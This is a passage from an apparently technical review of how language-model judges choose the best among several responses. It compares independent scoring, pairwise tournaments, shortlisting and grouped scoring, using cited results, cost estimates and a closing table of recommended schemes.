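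The proofs ProofGrader chose had an average expert score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a scorer that could only mark proofs as correct or incorrect. Always choosing the best proof would have given 4.62. ProofGrader also did better than knockout and all-pairs tournaments at every list length, although both tournaments used o3 as the judge.

For 16 proofs, a single knockout takes 15 comparisons, or 30 calls if each pair is compared in both orders. ProofGrader makes 80 calls because it scores each proof five times. Ma and colleagues describe comparison as needing much more computation than their method, which is true of the all-pairs tournament, with its 120 comparisons, but not of a single knockout. Some of ProofGrader's advantage could come from the repeated scoring, although a single score with the same information was nearly as close to the experts' scores, with an average error of 0.98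 points compared with 0.93 for the median of five.

The evidence for comparison includes Guan and Du's tournament, in which five judges compare two responses on different aspects. With eight responses per problem, the tournament gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of language model and test, against a vote on the final answer, the pointwise scorer Skywork-Reward-V2, and yes-or-no approval by the same five judges. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on legal chess moves, where the vote scored 99.0% and the tournament 98.7%.

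Replacing Skywork-Reward-V2 with the tournament changes the model and the instructions as well as the scheme. The approval method separates these changes because it uses the same models and aspects as the tournament but judges each response alone. The table starts from Skywork-Reward-V2's accuracy and shows how many percentage points each step adds.

| Problems | Language model | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Change with approval by five judges | Further change with comparison |
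| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 68.0% | +10.0 | +4.7 |
| Harvard-MIT | GPT-5.2 | 30.1% | +6.5 | +3.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.2 | 11.7% | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Legal chess moves | GPT-5.2 | 58.3% | +3.7 | +8.0 |
| AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Harvard-MIT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 0.0 | +4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | +3.0 | +3.3 |
| Legal chess moves | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | −0.7 | +1.3 |

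Comparison helped in every row, but changing the judges helped more on the mathematics problems with GPT-5.2. Guan and Du also tested the difference between comparison and approval on finding the strongest chess move. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in seven of these ten tests. The tournament used more computation, with 70 calls per problem compared with 40 for approval.

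The results in the *Reward Reasoning Model* paper are harder to attribute to comparison. On lists of 32 responses, its 32-billion-parameter judge scored 77.4% and the pointwise scorer, Skywork-Reward, scored 55.8%, but the gap could also come from the different base models and training data or from the judge's written reasoning. GPT-4o averaged only 56.0% when picking the best response from the whole set, so seeing the responses together was not enough to produce the gain.

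The paper also trained a pairwise judge on the same data from the same base model, but without written reasoning. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, this judge was right on 90.9% of pairs, and the reasoning judge on 98.3%. Both read two responses at a time, so comparison can't explain the difference. Skywork-Reward was right on 98.1% of the same pairs, and its overall RewardBench score was higher than the reasoning judge's, at 94.3% against 91.2%. Its poor results on the lists of 32 are therefore probably due more to unfamiliar material than to scoring responses one at a time.

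Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways, by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs, but declared only 3.9% tied when it compared them directly. Direct comparison raised recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick, from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 with one deliberately unhelpful response, which raised both recovery figures.

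The advantage was less reliable with four responses. In one analysis of 3,741 prompts, adding up the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost no prompts had comparisons for all six pairs. In a stricter test that compared every pair and counted the tokens, comparison with either GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5 did worse than scoring with the same model.

### Why the results conflict

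Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how informative the pointwise scores were. Guan and Du's judges could only approve or reject a response, so each response received zero to five approvals and ties were likely. Landesberg's judge also often gave tied scores. Comparison has an advantage in both cases because it can separate responses with equal scores. ProofGrader's scores were fine enough to distinguish an adequate proof from an excellent one, which left less for comparison to add.

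ProofGrader was also given a reference solution and a marking scheme. When o3 scored single proofs without them, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.68 points, and it overrated poor proofs in particular. The published prompts are all for scoring, so it is unclear whether the pairwise judge had the marking scheme too. If it didn't, the test compared two methods that had different information.

The marking scheme was also the one the human experts used. Replacing it with a newly generated one raised the average error from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20 points. Users' questions rarely come with a marking scheme, or with the reference solution that Ma and colleagues needed to generate one. Their result therefore applies best to examinations and to training on problems with known solutions.

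A reference answer alone can help, especially with weaker models. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had language models rate responses from 1 to 5 and measured how often the response that people preferred got the higher rating. Adding a reference answer raised the average accuracy of 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%, but that of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only from 80.0% to 81.7%.

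Comparison can also produce a winner without good evidence that one response is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score pairs of responses and then choose between them. The average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. On many questions with almost equal scores, the judges' choice changed when the test was repeated. An unstable choice does little harm if the responses are equally good, but extra comparisons then waste money.

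Comparing responses is the better first choice for a developer who has one model, no marking scheme and many tied scores. A detailed marking scheme or a stronger model may improve selection more than switching from scores to comparisons would.

### Scoring all the responses and comparing the best

A system can combine independent scoring with a knockout tournament by scoring every response and running the tournament among those with the highest scores. In the worked example, this processes half as much text as a full tournament and takes one fewer round. However, the scorer may eliminate the best response before the tournament begins.

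The earlier model of scoring errors shows how large this risk is. Suppose one response is better than 31 rivals of equal quality, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The pairwise judge prefers the best response to any rival 90% of the time.

| Scheme | Returns the best response if it leads by one point | If it leads by two points |
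| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | 17% | 48% |
| Bracket of the top eight | 45% | 65% |
| Bracket of all 32 | 59% | 59% |

With a lead of two points, the best response reaches the top eight 90% of the time. It then has to win three comparisons instead of five, so the shortlist is more accurate than the full bracket and uses less compute. With a lead of one point, it reaches the top eight only 62% of the time, and the full bracket is better. These figures assume that the scorer and the judge make independent errors. Both could prefer a persuasive wrong response, particularly if they are the same model.

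If four rounds take too long, the system can compare every pair among the top four responses. This takes two rounds, or ten seconds, and 120,800 tokens in total. But when the best response has a lead of one point, it makes the top four only 42% of the time.

*Flash-BoN* (2026) tests shortlisting on image and video generation, using the same model to score candidates and to compare them. Comparing the shortlisted candidates gave better results than scoring alone, and more comparisons improved selection further. When time was short, comparing every pair from the start did worse than scoring alone because it left less time to generate candidates.

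The same trade-off applies to text. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the money spent on the 190,000 extra input tokens that the full bracket uses in the worked example would pay for about 15 more responses and their scores. Whether that is a better use of the money depends on how often the list lacks a correct response.

### Scoring many responses in one pass

A model can also read several responses together and give each a score. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlashEvaluator*, do this for all the candidates at once. Their main application is a video app, Kuaishou, where each candidate is an ordered list of videos. The model works in four steps:

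1. It processes the information about the user once.
2. It processes each distinct video once, even if the video appears in many lists.
3. It assembles the results into a representation of each list.
4. It lets these representations influence one another, and then outputs a score for every list.

As described, the last step doesn't depend on the order of the candidates, so it should have no position bias. Adding or removing a candidate can still change the others' scores. One pass produces all the scores, so the system then only has to pick the candidate with the highest score.

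With 50 candidate lists, FlashEvaluator reduced waiting time by 44% and handled 114% more requests per second than Kuaishou's previous system, which scored the lists one by one. Much of the saving comes from processing each video once, even if it appears in several lists. If 50 lists of six videos draw on 60 different videos, the model processes 60 videos instead of 300. Written responses share much less material. In the worked example, processing the shared prompt once would save only 9% of the input, the same saving as ordinary caching.

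Feng and colleagues also tested the method on news summaries. They compared its word-overlap scores (ROUGE-1) with those of SimCLS, which scores each summary independently.

| Model that wrote the summaries | SimCLS, 16 summaries | FlashEvaluator, 16 summaries | FlashEvaluator, 64 summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-base | 42.12 | 41.28 | 42.36 |
| BART-Large | 44.46 | 44.52 | 44.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.29 | 40.46 | 41.47 |

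On lists of the same length, FlashEvaluator did worse than SimCLS with two of the three models, so processing the summaries together didn't improve its choices overall. It did better when it chose from 64 summaries, which still took less time than SimCLS needed for 16. That comparison leaves out the time needed to generate the 48 extra summaries, which is small only if generation is fast.

An ordinary language model can score smaller groups without a special design. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) presents SCORPIO, which puts responses into random groups of four, scores each group in one call and averages the scores over several such rounds. For the worked example, one round takes eight calls and 65,600 tokens, slightly fewer tokens than independent scoring.

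The paper limited every method to the budget needed for three rounds of pointwise scoring. SCORPIO's scores stabilised faster than those from pointwise scoring or V1, a tournament that repeatedly compares the better-scoring responses. Pointwise scoring also had more systematic error, which suggests that seeing other responses helped the model recognise correct ones. V1 sometimes had less systematic error than random groups, so choosing opponents by score can be useful.

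### Matching the scheme to the task

The results in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also favour combining different criteria over repeating the same evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of attempts at computer-terminal tasks. Repeating each evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, while each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%.

In the table below, a short list has up to about eight responses, few enough for many systems to run all the comparisons in a round-robin at once. The recommendations are starting points for developers to test on their own prompts.

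| Kind of scorer | List | Time limit | To find the best response | To rank every response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise, with repeatable scores and few ties | Any length | One round | Score each response once and take the highest | Sort the same scores |
| Pointwise, with scores that vary between calls | Any length | One round | Average several scores per response | Sort the averages |
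| Pointwise, with many ties | Any length | Two rounds or more | Compare the responses tied for first place | Compare responses within each tied group |
| Pairwise | Short | One round | Round-robin | Round-robin |
| Pairwise | Short | Several rounds | Bracket, with extra votes in the late rounds | Round-robin |
| Pairwise | Long | One round | Compare with several reference responses | Fit ratings to a sample of pairs |
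| Pairwise | Long | Several rounds | Bracket | Fit ratings, choosing opponents with similar ratings |
| Pairwise | Responses arrive one by one | Little time after the last response | Linear search, replacing the current best only if the challenger wins in both orders | Compare each new response with several earlier ones and fit ratings |
| Pointwise and pairwise | Long | About four rounds | Score all, then run a bracket of the top eight | Sort by score, then use a round-robin to reorder the top eight |
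| Reads many responses at once | Fits in one call | One round | Repeat the call with the responses shuffled and take a vote | Average the scores over several shuffled calls |
| Reads many responses at once | Too long for one call | Several rounds | Knockout between groups | Average the scores over random groups |
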